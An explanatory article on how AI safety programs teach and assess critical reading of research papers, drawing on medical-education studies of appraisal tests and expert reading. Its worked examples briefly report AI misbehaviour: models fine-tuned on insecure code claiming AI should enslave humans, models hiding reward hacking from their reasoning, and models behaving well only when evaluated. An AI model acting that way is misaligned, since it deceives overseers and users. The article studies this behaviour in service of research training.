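# Teaching critical paper reading in AI safety training programs and research groups

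## What critical paper reading is and who teaches it in AI safety

Critical paper reading means judging whether a paper's methods and results support its claims, and how far those claims hold outside the study's setting. Medical educators call it critical appraisal. *Comparison of the Informed Health Choices Key Concepts Framework to other frameworks*, a systematic review of ways to teach people to think about health claims, dates their efforts to 1981. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, training programs and research groups now try to teach newcomers the same skill. Most of the strong evidence on whether such teaching works still comes from medicine and from journals that train their reviewers.

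*Dissecting Through the Literature* (Almutairi, Alsarraf and colleagues, 2024) describes appraisal as weighing a study's credibility, its strengths and weaknesses, and its relevance to a particular context. In practice, a reader must be able to state the main claim, identify the evidence for it, name what else could explain the result, and decide how much to believe.

*Emergent Misalignment*, for example, a paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues that the research fellowship MATS lists among its fellows' work, claims that narrow training can make a language model misbehave broadly. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to write insecure code without telling the user. As evidence, they report the models' replies to prompts unrelated to code, which included assertions that AI should enslave humans. One rival explanation is that insecure code in the training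 data causes the misbehavior regardless of context. The researchers tested this by changing the dataset so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect went away. Another is that the training had only removed the habit of refusing, but models altered to accept harmful requests behaved differently. The effect was strongest in two models, and every fine-tuned model sometimes behaved well. A careful reader would accept that the effect exists and that the code alone does not produce it, but would stay unsure how large it is in models the researchers didn't test. The researchers themselves leave open why it happens.

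Critical reading depends on comprehension, which is a separate skill. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, another paper on the MATS list, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to admit when a planted hint had swayed its answer. They then trained it further in a setting that rewarded following misleading hints. At the end, 6% of its responses were undetected "reward hacks", compared with 88% for a model that hadn't been trained to admit the influence of hints. The 6% counts only the cheating that the model fails to mention, and the training lowered it by making the model mention the hints far more often. A reader who mistook it for the total rate of cheating could end up criticizing a claim nobody had made.

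In *Fill in the blanks*, Hibbs (2015) wants students to understand a paper before they attack it, and warns against both naive acceptance of its conclusions and "scatter-gun" criticism. Scatter-gun criticism matters for teaching because it can look like skill. A student who doubts everything will catch many flawed claims but also reject the sound ones. A course should build discernment, the ability to tell sound claims from flawed ones.

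Keeping up with the literature also differs from critical reading, because it is mostly choosing what not to read. *Comparison of the Informed Health Choices Key Concepts Framework to other frameworks* quotes a medical guide that assumes clinicians are already behind. The guide advises them to discard most articles on quite preliminary evidence so that they have time for the few that are valid and useful. This is sensible advice, but a researcher can follow it for years and stay aware of new papers without ever checking a result.

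### The parts of a machine learning paper

Most machine learning papers share a layout. The abstract gives the claim and the best numbers. The introduction sets out the problem and usually lists the paper's contributions, and a related-work section places them among earlier papers. The method section then describes what the researchers built or did, and the experiments section reports the models, datasets and scores. A discussion of limitations usually follows. The appendix holds the prompts, training settings and extra results, and is often longer than the main text. Much of critical reading is checking whether the experiments support the claims in the abstract, which may refer to "language models" in general when the experiments cover only two.

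A *baseline* is the score that a simpler or older method gets on the same task. A number like 6% means little without one. Turpin and colleagues had two baselines, 88% with no special training and 99% with an existing technique meant to reduce bias. The existing technique did worse than no special training, so 88% is the harder baseline to beat, and reporting only the 99% would have made the paper's own method look better by comparison. Weak baselines like this are hard to spot for a reader who doesn't know what else the researchers could have tried.

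In an *ablation*, researchers remove one component of a method and rerun the experiment. If the score barely changes, that component contributed little to it, however prominent it is in the paper.

*Peer review* is the process in which other researchers read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. *On the benefits of systematic reviews for wildlife parasitology* argues for appraising studies in that field and points out that peer-reviewed work can still be unreliable or wrong. It separates internal validity (whether the study supports its conclusion for the cases studied) from external validity (whether the conclusion carries over to other cases).

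### Why safety researchers need the skill

A *preprint* is a manuscript that its authors post to a public server without waiting for peer review. The best known server in computing is arXiv, whose volunteer moderators screen papers for scope and basic standards but do not referee them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about posting preprints, and nine called it a community norm. The reasons mentioned included visibility, fear that a rival would publish first, and flaws in the review system.

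Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints later pass peer review, but readers act on preprints before then. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) counted 4,451 citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation, and 41.9% of them were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The share is higher in some areas of safety research. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) assembled 50 papers on the security of AI agents, of which 37 were preprints and only 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues. Its rule of treating a claim that rests on a single preprint as provisional is reasonable for any reader.

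Some of the AI safety literature is never written up as papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review restricted to peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it leaves out a significant part of the field, including discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers post and criticise ideas. Comments there can amount to a serious review. But the founders of the Alignment Journal say that this feedback is extremely uneven and that often only the most popular work gets a deep expert reading. They have a journal to promote, which is a reason to discount their claim somewhat. The journal, declared open for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026), pays its reviewers and asks that an article's claims be "worthy of belief". With few exceptions, it also requires authors to post a preprint before submitting,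 so a paper's first readers will still see it before it has been reviewed.

There is also much more to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up research and writing. On October 1 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every field on the server, so they are only a rough guide to safety research. For arXiv's AI category alone, Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, puts the growth at more than sixfold in two years. Some of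 the new papers are so careless that arXiv now threatens to suspend authors for a year if they leave in unchecked AI output such as invented references, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.

Safety claims are also harder to check than most. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary machine learning papers set out to show what a system can do, while safety papers must often show what it cannot be made to do. A score of 99.9% is enough to show that a system can do something, but a safety claim also has to account for the remaining 0.1%. A model that behaves well only under evaluation could also pass the test and still be dangerous. Navaie concludes that readers should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. This is best read as placing the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, since readers who actually concluded that every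 claim was false would fall into the blanket suspicion that Hibbs warns against.

### Programs and practices

Three organisations appear repeatedly in accounts of how people enter AI safety. One is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers who supervise a project. Its winter 2025 cohort had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors, and a ten-week research phase.

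ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the engineering side of safety research. In its coding tutorials, learners build a small language model from scratch and run standard experiments on a model's internal workings.

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. In its free online course *Technical AI Safety*, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing before each two-hour discussion with around eight peers.

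Most of the teaching practices are older than the field of AI safety. In a journal club, a group meets regularly to discuss a paper that its members have agreed to read. Reading methods and checklists give readers a fixed order of work or a set of questions to ask about any paper. Practice reviewing, or mock reviewing, means writing a conference-style review that does not affect whether the paper is accepted. In a shadow committee, trainees review a conference's real submissions in parallel with the official committee. Reproduction means repeating a published result, either with the original code or from scratch. In guided discussion, a facilitator, who may or may not be an expert, asks questions and keeps everyone engaged. In mentor feedback, the least formal of these practices, a senior researcher looks at a learner's assessment of a paper and points out what they missed. Some learners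 now also ask an AI assistant their questions.

### How to read the evidence on teaching

Some researchers have observed readers, for example by asking experts and students to think aloud while reading the same paper. This can show what experts do differently, but it cannot establish that students who copy them will improve, because the experts' habits may come from knowledge the students lack.

In surveys, learners say what they thought of a course or rate their own skill, usually from 1 to 10. Surveys are easy to run, and many programs have no other form of evaluation. But a self-rating measures confidence, which a course can raise without improving ability.

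A before-and-after comparison tests the same people at the start and end of a course. If the average rises from 4 flaws found to 5, the course may have caused the increase. But the second paper's flaws may have been easier to find, the learners may have picked up the skill from ten weeks of research, or the weakest learners may have dropped out before the second test. A control group that takes both tests without the course addresses many of these problems, because practice and an easier paper would raise its scores too.

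MATS selects its fellows in several stages that can include interviews and work tests, so comparing fellows with rejected applicants would partly measure the effect of selection. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the course or the control group by chance. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average even in traits nobody measured, such as motivation, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the course.

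Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert the difference to an *effect size*, the gap between the group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of trained group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If trained readers find 5 flaws on average, the control group finds 4, and the standard deviation is 2, then the effect size d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained reader would score higher than about 69% of the control group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. However, a small effect from a one-hour exercise may be more useful than a medium effect from a semester of training.

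A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true value. In a trial of a course with 20 people in each group, an effect size of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.1, so the course might work very well or not at all. With 200 people in each group, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.7. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that a course failed, especially when the trial was small.

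Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. The 95% interval for that result runs from 0 to 27.8%. (For zero cases out of n, the method he uses gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84).) He infers that the practice cannot be common, even allowing for some under-counting. But the interval accounts only for chance in which ten papers were chosen, not for miscounting. Navaie did all the coding himself, and he was proposing a new code of research conduct partly on the basis of this result. Also, other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out, when the paper can no longer cite them. The count is therefore decent evidence that alignment papers seldom have outside verification when they are published, but we can infer little from it about how many receive it later.

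## How the skill is measured

Finding out whether a course improves critical reading requires scoring the readers. Methods range from the easiest, asking readers how good they are, to the most demanding, giving them papers with known errors and counting how many they find. A good instrument is *reliable* if a second marker or a second sitting would give much the same score. It is also *valid* if the score reflects the skill itself rather than something related, such as confidence or a memory for definitions. Nearly all the existing instruments come from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on research that the doctor has appraised.

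### Self-ratings

A typical self-rating item is "I know what to look for in a manuscript when conducting a peer review", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) reports how doctoral students in Berlin answered this item and seven others before and after an 18-week course. The average answer rose from 2.8 to 4.2. Each student also wrote one review before the course and one after it, and two editors at *The BMJ*, a medical journal, rated the reviews without knowing when each was written. The editors' average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83, also on a five-point scale.

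The students' own estimate of their improvement was about 1.75 standard deviations of the pre-course scores, and the editors' estimate was 0.5. The two scales don't measure quite the same thing, since a student could learn what to look for and still write a mediocre review. Even so, a program that collected only self-ratings would have reported an effect more than three times as large as the editors' estimate. ARENA, for example, relies on participant surveys.

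Self-ratings might still be useful if they ranked learners correctly. Lai and Teng (2011), in *Self-perceived competence correlates poorly with objectively measured competence in Evidence Based Medicine*, compared the self-ratings of 45 final-year medical students with their scores on a written test of the same skills. The students rated their skill at appraising evidence at 78% of the maximum on average, but scored 49% on it. The correlation between rating and score was 0.24, so the ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. With only 45 students, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.50, so the ratings could be moderately informative or worthless. The students' answers also seemed inconsistent, since about 95% were confident they could appraise at least some types of study, but none reported being able to tell a good study from a not-so-good one "often".

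### Response shift

Comparing students' self-ratings from before and after a course can hide improvement, because their standards may change as they learn. Psychologists call this *response shift*. For example, a student might rate her critical reading at 6 out of 10 before a course, when she has little idea how much there is to check. Ten weeks later she reads far better, but she also knows what good reading involves, so she gives herself a 6 again. If asked now where she started, she says 3. Her measured improvement is either 0 or 3 points, depending on which starting rating the program uses.

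*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) traces work on the problem to five studies that Howard and colleagues published together in 1979. An Air Force workshop was supposed to make participants less dogmatic, but their self-ratings suggested that it had made them more so. In interviews, participants explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. Howard's team then repeated the workshop with two groups. The group that rated themselves before and after showed no change. In the group that gave both ratings at the end, 71% reported having become less dogmatic.

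In a *retrospective pretest*, students rate their starting level after the course has ended. The best evidence for this method is Howard's fifth study, of a semester-long course in helping skills. Judges who rated the students' interviews with clients found an improvement. The retrospective ratings also showed one, while the ordinary before-and-after ratings showed no overall effect. The students could recall their original ratings almost exactly, so forgetting doesn't explain why their retrospective ratings were different.

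When people look back and rate what they knew before a course, they may lower their rating for reasons unrelated to learning. Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, asked students how much they knew about the epidemiology of infectious disease. Some then took a course on it, and others took a health course that didn't cover it. Looking back three months later, the epidemiology students rated their starting knowledge 0.16 points lower than they had at first, on a six-point scale. The other students rated theirs 0.30 points lower, even though they hadn't been taught the subject.

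People may remember their starting level as lower than it was because they expect a course to have taught them something, or because they want to justify the effort. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014) discuss both explanations in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, and cite a trial in which retrospective ratings showed a considerable improvement after a course that had no effect. In their own study, 83 medical students revised their starting level downward on 26 of 33 learning objectives, but the shift was small, with an average effect size of 0.18. Those objectives were concrete, such as knowing the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease. Students can probably misjudge their starting level more badly on something as vague as "evaluating papers", though these studies didn't test that.

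A program that can only run a survey could ask learners to rate their starting skill twice, once before the program and once in retrospect, and report both ratings, as some researchers reviewed by Nimon and Allen recommend. If the two differ, learners have probably changed the standard they judge themselves by, but a skill test is needed to tell which rating is more accurate.

### Knowledge tests

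The Berlin questionnaire has 15 multiple-choice questions, each worth one point. Fritsche, Greenhalgh and colleagues wrote two equivalent sets so that learners needn't see the same questions twice (*Do short courses in evidence based medicine improve knowledge and skills?*, 2002). *The Merits of a Two-Day Evidence-Based Medicine Course for Surgical Residents* gives an example adapted for surgeons. In a trial of a drug taken before surgery, 4 of 4,000 patients given the drug died of a heart attack, against 8 of 4,000 given a placebo. Learners must work out how many patients doctors need to treat to prevent one death. A reader who noticed only that the drug halved the risk would overestimate its benefit, because the risk fell only from 0.2% to 0.1%, which means doctors must treat 1,000 patients to prevent one death.

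Fritsche and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely people's scores on a test's questions correlate. They considered values above 0.7 satisfactory, and their two sets of questions scored 0.75 and 0.82. As evidence of validity, they reported that average scores rose with expertise, from 4.2 points for medical students with no training to 6.3 for doctors about to take a course and 11.9 for experts. Guessing among the five options for each question would give an average of 3 points, so the students knew little of what the test measures.

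Multiple choice is weak because readers can learn from each question where to look. In the surgical example, they are asked for the number of patients treated per death prevented. A doctor reading the published trial would have to think of that calculation unprompted, perhaps despite an abstract that emphasizes a 50% reduction.

The Fresno test comes closer to unprompted reading. *Validation of the Fresno test of competence in evidence based medicine* (Ramos, Schafer and Tracz, 2003) describes a test that begins with two clinical scenarios and has 12 questions worth a total of 212 points. Test-takers write open answers, which markers score against a rubric, and complete some calculations. In one question, they must write down what they would consider in deciding whether a study is valid, and they get marks only for the issues they come up with themselves.

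Pairs of markers agreed well, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98 on individual questions, and alpha was 0.88. Novices averaged 95.6 points and experts 147.5. The experts were volunteers who described themselves as experts, which is a loose definition, but the gap is large. The test takes about 40 minutes to sit and 12 to grade, according to *A Measure of the Impact on Real-Time Patient Care* (Brown, Varadhan and colleagues, 2024). For a cohort of 80 people tested before and after a course, grading alone would take 32 hours.

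In a response headed *The Fresno test of competence in evidence based medicine appears to …*, critics pointed out that the test had only one set of scenarios and that Ramos and colleagues had published the scoring rubric with it. Anyone could teach to the test, and a new version might not be as reliable. The critics added that Ramos and colleagues recommended the test for measuring change after teaching without showing that scores change when people learn.

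Later studies did find that scores change, but a total score can hide a decline in critical appraisal, the skill that matters most here. In *Fresno test of competency*, Khan and Evans found that students improved on several skills after a course, while their scores on the critical appraisal questions (relevance, validity and magnitude) went down. Since the test also covers framing a question and searching databases, a course could raise the total without making students better at judging papers.

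The choice of test can also change how well a course seems to have worked. In *How to choose an evidence-based medicine knowledge test for medical students?*, Buljan, Jerončić and colleagues (2018) gave 39 students the Berlin questionnaire, the Fresno test and the ACE test (15 yes-or-no questions) before and after a one-week course. Afterwards the typical student scored 73% on ACE, 60% on Berlin and 45% on Fresno, but the typical gain was largest on Fresno, at 31 percentage points, compared with 13 on each of the other two.

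Guessing explains part of this. The median ACE score before the course was 8 out of 15, about what a student would get by guessing, whereas the median Fresno score was 11 out of 124, which left far more room to improve. Buljan and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no significant correlation between Berlin scores and scores on an adapted Fresno test. If the two tests rank people differently, a gain on one isn't the same finding as a gain on the other, even when researchers have converted both to effect sizes.

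### Ratings of a written critique

People can do well on a knowledge test without reading a whole paper. The reviews they write for journals are a more natural sample of the skill, and editors can rate them. The best-known scale is the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), which researchers developed at *The BMJ*. Seven items cover the importance of the research question, the originality of the paper, its methods, its presentation, the interpretation of its results, and whether the reviewer's comments are constructive and backed by evidence. An eighth is an overall judgment. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reproduces the methods item as "Did the reviewer clearly identify the strengths and weaknesses of the method". The editor answers from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("comprehensive"), and the score is usually the mean of the items.

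Editors agree only moderately about the quality of reviews. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) gives a weighted kappa of 0.83 from the RQI's original validation, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement has been lower in practice. Rohmann and colleagues, who used only the overall item, found values of about 0.5 for each pair of editors. They averaged two editors' ratings, which removes some of the noise.

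Validity is the bigger worry. Superchi and colleagues found 24 tools for rating reviews, and none defined quality. Of the 18 with more than one item, only one covered whether the reviewer had commented on the statistics. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* points out that an editor using the RQI records whether the reviewer discussed a topic, but need not check whether the reviewer was right about it. A long, courteous, well-referenced review that wrongly criticizes a sound method could therefore score well.

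*Development of ARCADIA*, which describes a newer tool, does define quality: a good report helps editors reach a fair decision and helps authors improve the manuscript. That aim is sensible for a journal, but in a course on critical reading it would measure tact and clear writing along with the skill, and a learner could improve a great deal on those alone.

### Agreement with expert verdicts

Comparing learners' and experts' verdicts on the same papers is a more direct check on accuracy. Buchberger, Mattivi and colleagues measured students' agreement with expert assessments of study quality, among other outcomes, after short courses in evidence-based medicine. Organisers of a shadow committee can also compare its decisions with the official committee's, as at the software engineering conference ICSE.

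The raw percentage of agreement can mislead badly. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that experts judge 7 of 10 papers unsound, and a learner who distrusts everything calls all 10 unsound. The learner agrees with the experts 70% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party uses each verdict. For someone who always answers "unsound", observed and expected agreement with the experts are both 70%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or zero.

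A harder problem is that the experts may be wrong or disagree with one another. A learner who spots a flaw that the panel missed loses marks for it. Where two experts agree only moderately, a learner can't be expected to match either closely. Using the consensus of several experts helps, as does asking learners for their reasons, since a learner can reach the right verdict through a bad argument.

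### Seeded-error tests

Researchers can avoid depending on expert opinion by planting the errors themselves. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. Reviewers for *The BMJ* then wrote ordinary reviews. Two researchers, who didn't know which reviewers had received training, counted how many of the nine major errors each review mentioned.

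This scoring rule depends little on taste, so the scores are reliable. The two counts agreed at 0.91 (an intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores), compared with 0.65 for editors rating the same reviews on the RQI. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which left plenty of room for improvement. They most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences which patients get the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, against fewer than 40% of the others. This is some evidence of validity, because reviewers who noticed the worst problem were also more likely to reach the right verdict.

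The count has weaknesses, some of which Schroter and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors may see no point in listing the other seven, so a low score doesn't always mean the reviewer missed them. The test papers were much worse than those *The BMJ* normally sends out. Some reviewers found the original articles online. A few of them assumed the papers were good because a journal had published them, while others suspected that errors had been added and looked harder. The papers may also differ in difficulty, so it helps to vary the order in which readers get them.

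The scoring also does not penalise false criticism. A reviewer who lists 30 objections, of which four match planted errors, scores higher than one who makes three correct objections. Requiring reviewers to name the specific error offers some protection, but a reader can still learn a stock list of complaints (the sample is small, the randomisation may be biased, the outcome is subjective) and apply it to any paper.

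### Discernment and general suspicion

All three papers that Schroter and colleagues gave reviewers to assess deserved rejection. Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, but nobody could tell whether they had become better judges or merely harsher ones. A test also needs to include papers that a good reader should accept to distinguish the two.

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. Imagine that every paper leaves the reader with some degree of unease, and that flawed papers cause more of it on average. The reader flags a paper when the unease passes a threshold. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed papers flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound papers flagged. A reader can raise the hit rate just by lowering the threshold, but the false-alarm rate then rises as well. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two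 kinds of paper are in the reader's mind, wherever the threshold lies:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell flawed papers from sound ones at all.

In this example with invented numbers, a reader judges 10 flawed papers and 10 sound ones before a course, and as many again after it. Before the course she flags 8 of the flawed papers and 6 of the sound ones, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. After it she flags 9 and 8, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. She now flags more of the flawed papers but is slightly worse at telling them from sound ones. The table adds another invented course, after which she also flags 9 flawed papers but only 4 sound ones.

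| | Flawed papers flagged (of 10) | Sound papers flagged (of 10) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 8 | 6 | 0.59 |
| After a course that breeds suspicion | 9 | 8 | 0.44 |
| After a course that builds discernment | 9 | 4 | 1.53 |

If the researchers had used only flawed papers, they would have seen the same rise from 8 to 9 for both courses and rated them equally good. A test of critical reading therefore needs sound papers as well as flawed ones.

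The fall in d′ from 0.59 to 0.44 could easily be luck, because with 10 papers of each kind, one person's d′ has a standard error of 0.6 or more. The suspicious course mainly moved the reader's threshold. If she had only lowered it until she caught 9 flawed papers, she would have flagged between 7 and 8 of the sound ones, which is almost what she did. To detect a change this small, researchers would have to pool the results of many readers, and asking each of them to read 40 papers is hardly practical. Short extracts, each containing one claim and the evidence for it, would make the reading manageable but would leave out the long appendices, where real problems often sit.

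### Tests for machine learning papers

No one appears to have published a validated test of how well people judge machine learning papers. The medical tests can't be used unchanged, because much of their content is about patients, diagnostic tests and treatment decisions. *Assessing competency in Evidence Based Practice* describes the Fresno test as unsuitable even for nursing.

Other professions have adapted the original test. For *Providing education on evidence-based practice improved knowledge but did not change behaviour*, one of the researchers wrote new scenarios for occupational therapists and dropped five of the more advanced statistical questions, which the study's workshop didn't cover. A machine learning version could have participants read about a method that beats its baseline by two points in a single training run, then say what else they would want to know. The rubric might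 give marks for mentioning repeated runs, the effort spent tuning the baseline, and overlap between the training and test data. Whoever writes it would have to check the new test's reliability and validity, since the figures for the original test don't apply to new questions.

Seeded errors should be easier to carry over. An experimenter could take the paper by Turpin and colleagues on reward hacking and delete the 88% baseline, leaving only the weaker comparison at 99%, or widen the claim in an abstract from the two models tested to language models in general. If the experimenter prepares a sound and an altered version of each paper and randomly assigns each reader one of them, the same set of papers can be used to measure both hits and false alarms.

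The sound versions are likely to be the hardest to prepare, because a published paper may have flaws of its own, and a reader who found one would be wrongly marked down for a false alarm. Test-makers could start from results that other teams have reproduced and have several experts look for remaining problems. They would also need to disguise the papers thoroughly or use unpublished ones, since most machine learning papers are free online and a reader could quickly find the original.

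## How experienced researchers read papers, compared with students

Most studies that compare experienced readers with students took place in biology departments. Nelms and Segura-Totten (2019), in *Expert–Novice Comparison Reveals Pedagogical Implications for Students' Analysis of Primary Literature*, asked six biology faculty and 11 undergraduates to think aloud while reading an article reporting that rats infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* avoid the smell of cats less than healthy rats do. Each session took about an hour, and the researchers counted how often readers did things like summarising a passage or criticising a claim.

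Hubbard, Dunbar and colleagues (2022), in *How do readers at different career stages approach reading*, gave 33 biologists a paper to read and asked which parts they had looked at and whether it proved the claim in its title. There was no time limit, but two-thirds finished in under five minutes, so the study is more about skimming than careful appraisal. The participants had volunteered after taking part in an earlier survey at the same university, reported in *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers* (Hubbard and Dunbar, 2017), so where the two studies agree, they don't count as independent findings.

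### What readers look at

Hubbard and colleagues called readers "data-centric" if they went to the figures and interpreted the results themselves, "narrative-centric" if they relied on the authors' description of the findings, and "holistic" if they did both.

| | Data-centric | Narrative-centric | Holistic | Read only the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (16) | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| PhD students (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
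| Postdoctoral researchers (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Academics (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The difference between undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. The result for academics is less clear. Hubbard and colleagues write that all of them were data-centric, but this excludes the two who read only the abstract. One of them was the only participant who knew her paper's topic very well, so she may not have needed to read further.

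In the survey, undergraduates ranked the abstract as the most important section for understanding a paper and the methods as the least important. Researchers put the figures and tables first, and academics ranked the methods third. Undergraduates may undervalue the methods partly because they can't follow them. Fewer than 30% found that section easy to read, compared with at least 76% of PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and academics. Valuing the methods doesn't always mean reading them, though, and only nine of the 33 people interviewed mentioned looking at them.

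Experts also look at figures differently. In *“Seeing” Data Like an Expert*, Harsh, Campillo and colleagues (2019) tracked the eye movements of 36 people answering questions about 26 graphs. They compared five groups of six to nine people, ranging from students outside the sciences to science faculty. Faculty spent a larger share of their time on the title, axis labels and legend, which explain what the data are. The least experienced students spent more of their time on the answer options. This may be exam technique, since every graph came with four possible answers, unlike the graphs in a real paper.

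The same study gives a reason to distrust students' accounts of how they read. People in all five groups said they began with the title and axes. Faculty and graduate students mostly did so on the three graphs the researchers checked, but undergraduates often didn't. The undergraduates seem to have known the recommended procedure without following it, which a survey alone would not have shown.

Experienced researchers don't share a single reading order. When Hubbard and Dunbar asked researchers for one piece of advice for a first-time reader, 60 of the 88 who replied recommended reading selectively. Only 28 suggested a particular order, and they disagreed. Some would go from the abstract to the figures, others from the abstract to the introduction and discussion, and three would ignore the methods.

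Experts sometimes read sections in their printed order. In *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers* (2024), another survey, 46% of senior researchers said that they read the text of the results after the abstract, introduction and methods, as printed, compared with only 29% of research students. Experts don't share one reading order, so three-pass reading, in which the reader goes through a paper three times in increasing detail, can't be justified as a copy of it. Repeated reading has somewhat more support, since 18 of the 88 researchers recommended it.

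### When readers judge and when they accept

Nelms and Segura-Totten found the biggest difference in how often readers evaluated the paper, meaning they judged its quality and gave a reason. All six faculty did this, but only two of the 11 students did. The table gives the average count per reader for several behaviours.

| | Faculty | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a passage | 33 | 10 |
| Summarising | 14.7 | 4.6 |
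| Analysing information correctly | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| Using prior knowledge | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Evaluating a claim or method | 9.2 | 0.55 |

Some of these differences may only mean that the faculty talked more. The published counts total about 105 behaviours for the average faculty member and 42 for the average student, a ratio of 2.5. Faculty summarised about three times as often as students, which is not much above that ratio, and their lead in correct analysis was slightly below it. But talking more can't explain why they evaluated the paper 17 times as often.

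Experts both summarise and judge papers. Their difference from students is clearer in the notes each group wrote. Students' notes mostly restated the text, and 21% added an inference or a judgment, compared with about 75% of the faculty's notes. One faculty member wrote "cat urine = high predation risk" under a figure to record an assumption in the article. A student wrote that the parasites are transmitted through food.

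Experts judge much less of what they read outside an experiment. Bazerman (1985), in *Physicists Reading Physics*, interviewed seven research physicists and watched four of them search for papers or read. They took most papers on trust, because most of their reading was outside the area they knew intimately. Theorists and experimentalists generally didn't question each other's papers. Even when reading papers close to their own work, the physicists often skipped the mathematical derivations and assumed they were correct. Only one, the head of a large laboratory, criticised most of what he read.

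The others became critical when they were thinking of using a result. One theorist was considering a new mathematical technique for his own calculations. He spent five minutes on the equations and a table of results, and saw that the method was accurate only after 15 terms, when he had hoped for five. The authors called it "practical and numerically stable", and he respected their judgment, so he spent another half hour on the paper. He found that the method needed more computing power than he had, and that the examples were too simple. He now took the authors' phrase as lukewarm praise and dropped the method without checking the equations.

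This is one person's reading, and Bazerman had no students to compare him with. But it suggests that an expert's critical reading depends on having something at stake, which students usually don't. In Hubbard and Dunbar's survey, 72% of second-year undergraduates said they read papers to find examples for exam answers, and 28% said they read to evaluate the data critically. Among final-year students, 76% said they read to evaluate the data critically.

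### Cognitive load

Nelms and Segura-Totten explain the difference between faculty and students with *cognitive load theory*. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, and a hard text may demand more than that. The load comes partly from the difficulty of the material and partly from its presentation. Experts cope better because they have *schemas*, organised knowledge in long-term memory that they can recall as a single unit. Chess masters, for example, remember positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees individual pieces.

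In the rat experiment, infected and healthy rats could each visit four corners of a pen. One faculty member recognised this as a factorial design with repeated measures, which to him was a single familiar idea, and said he would have done it the same way. A student has to keep track of two groups of rats, four corners, and the fact that the same rat can contribute data from every corner. That may leave the student little capacity to ask whether avoiding cat urine is a good measure of fear of predators.

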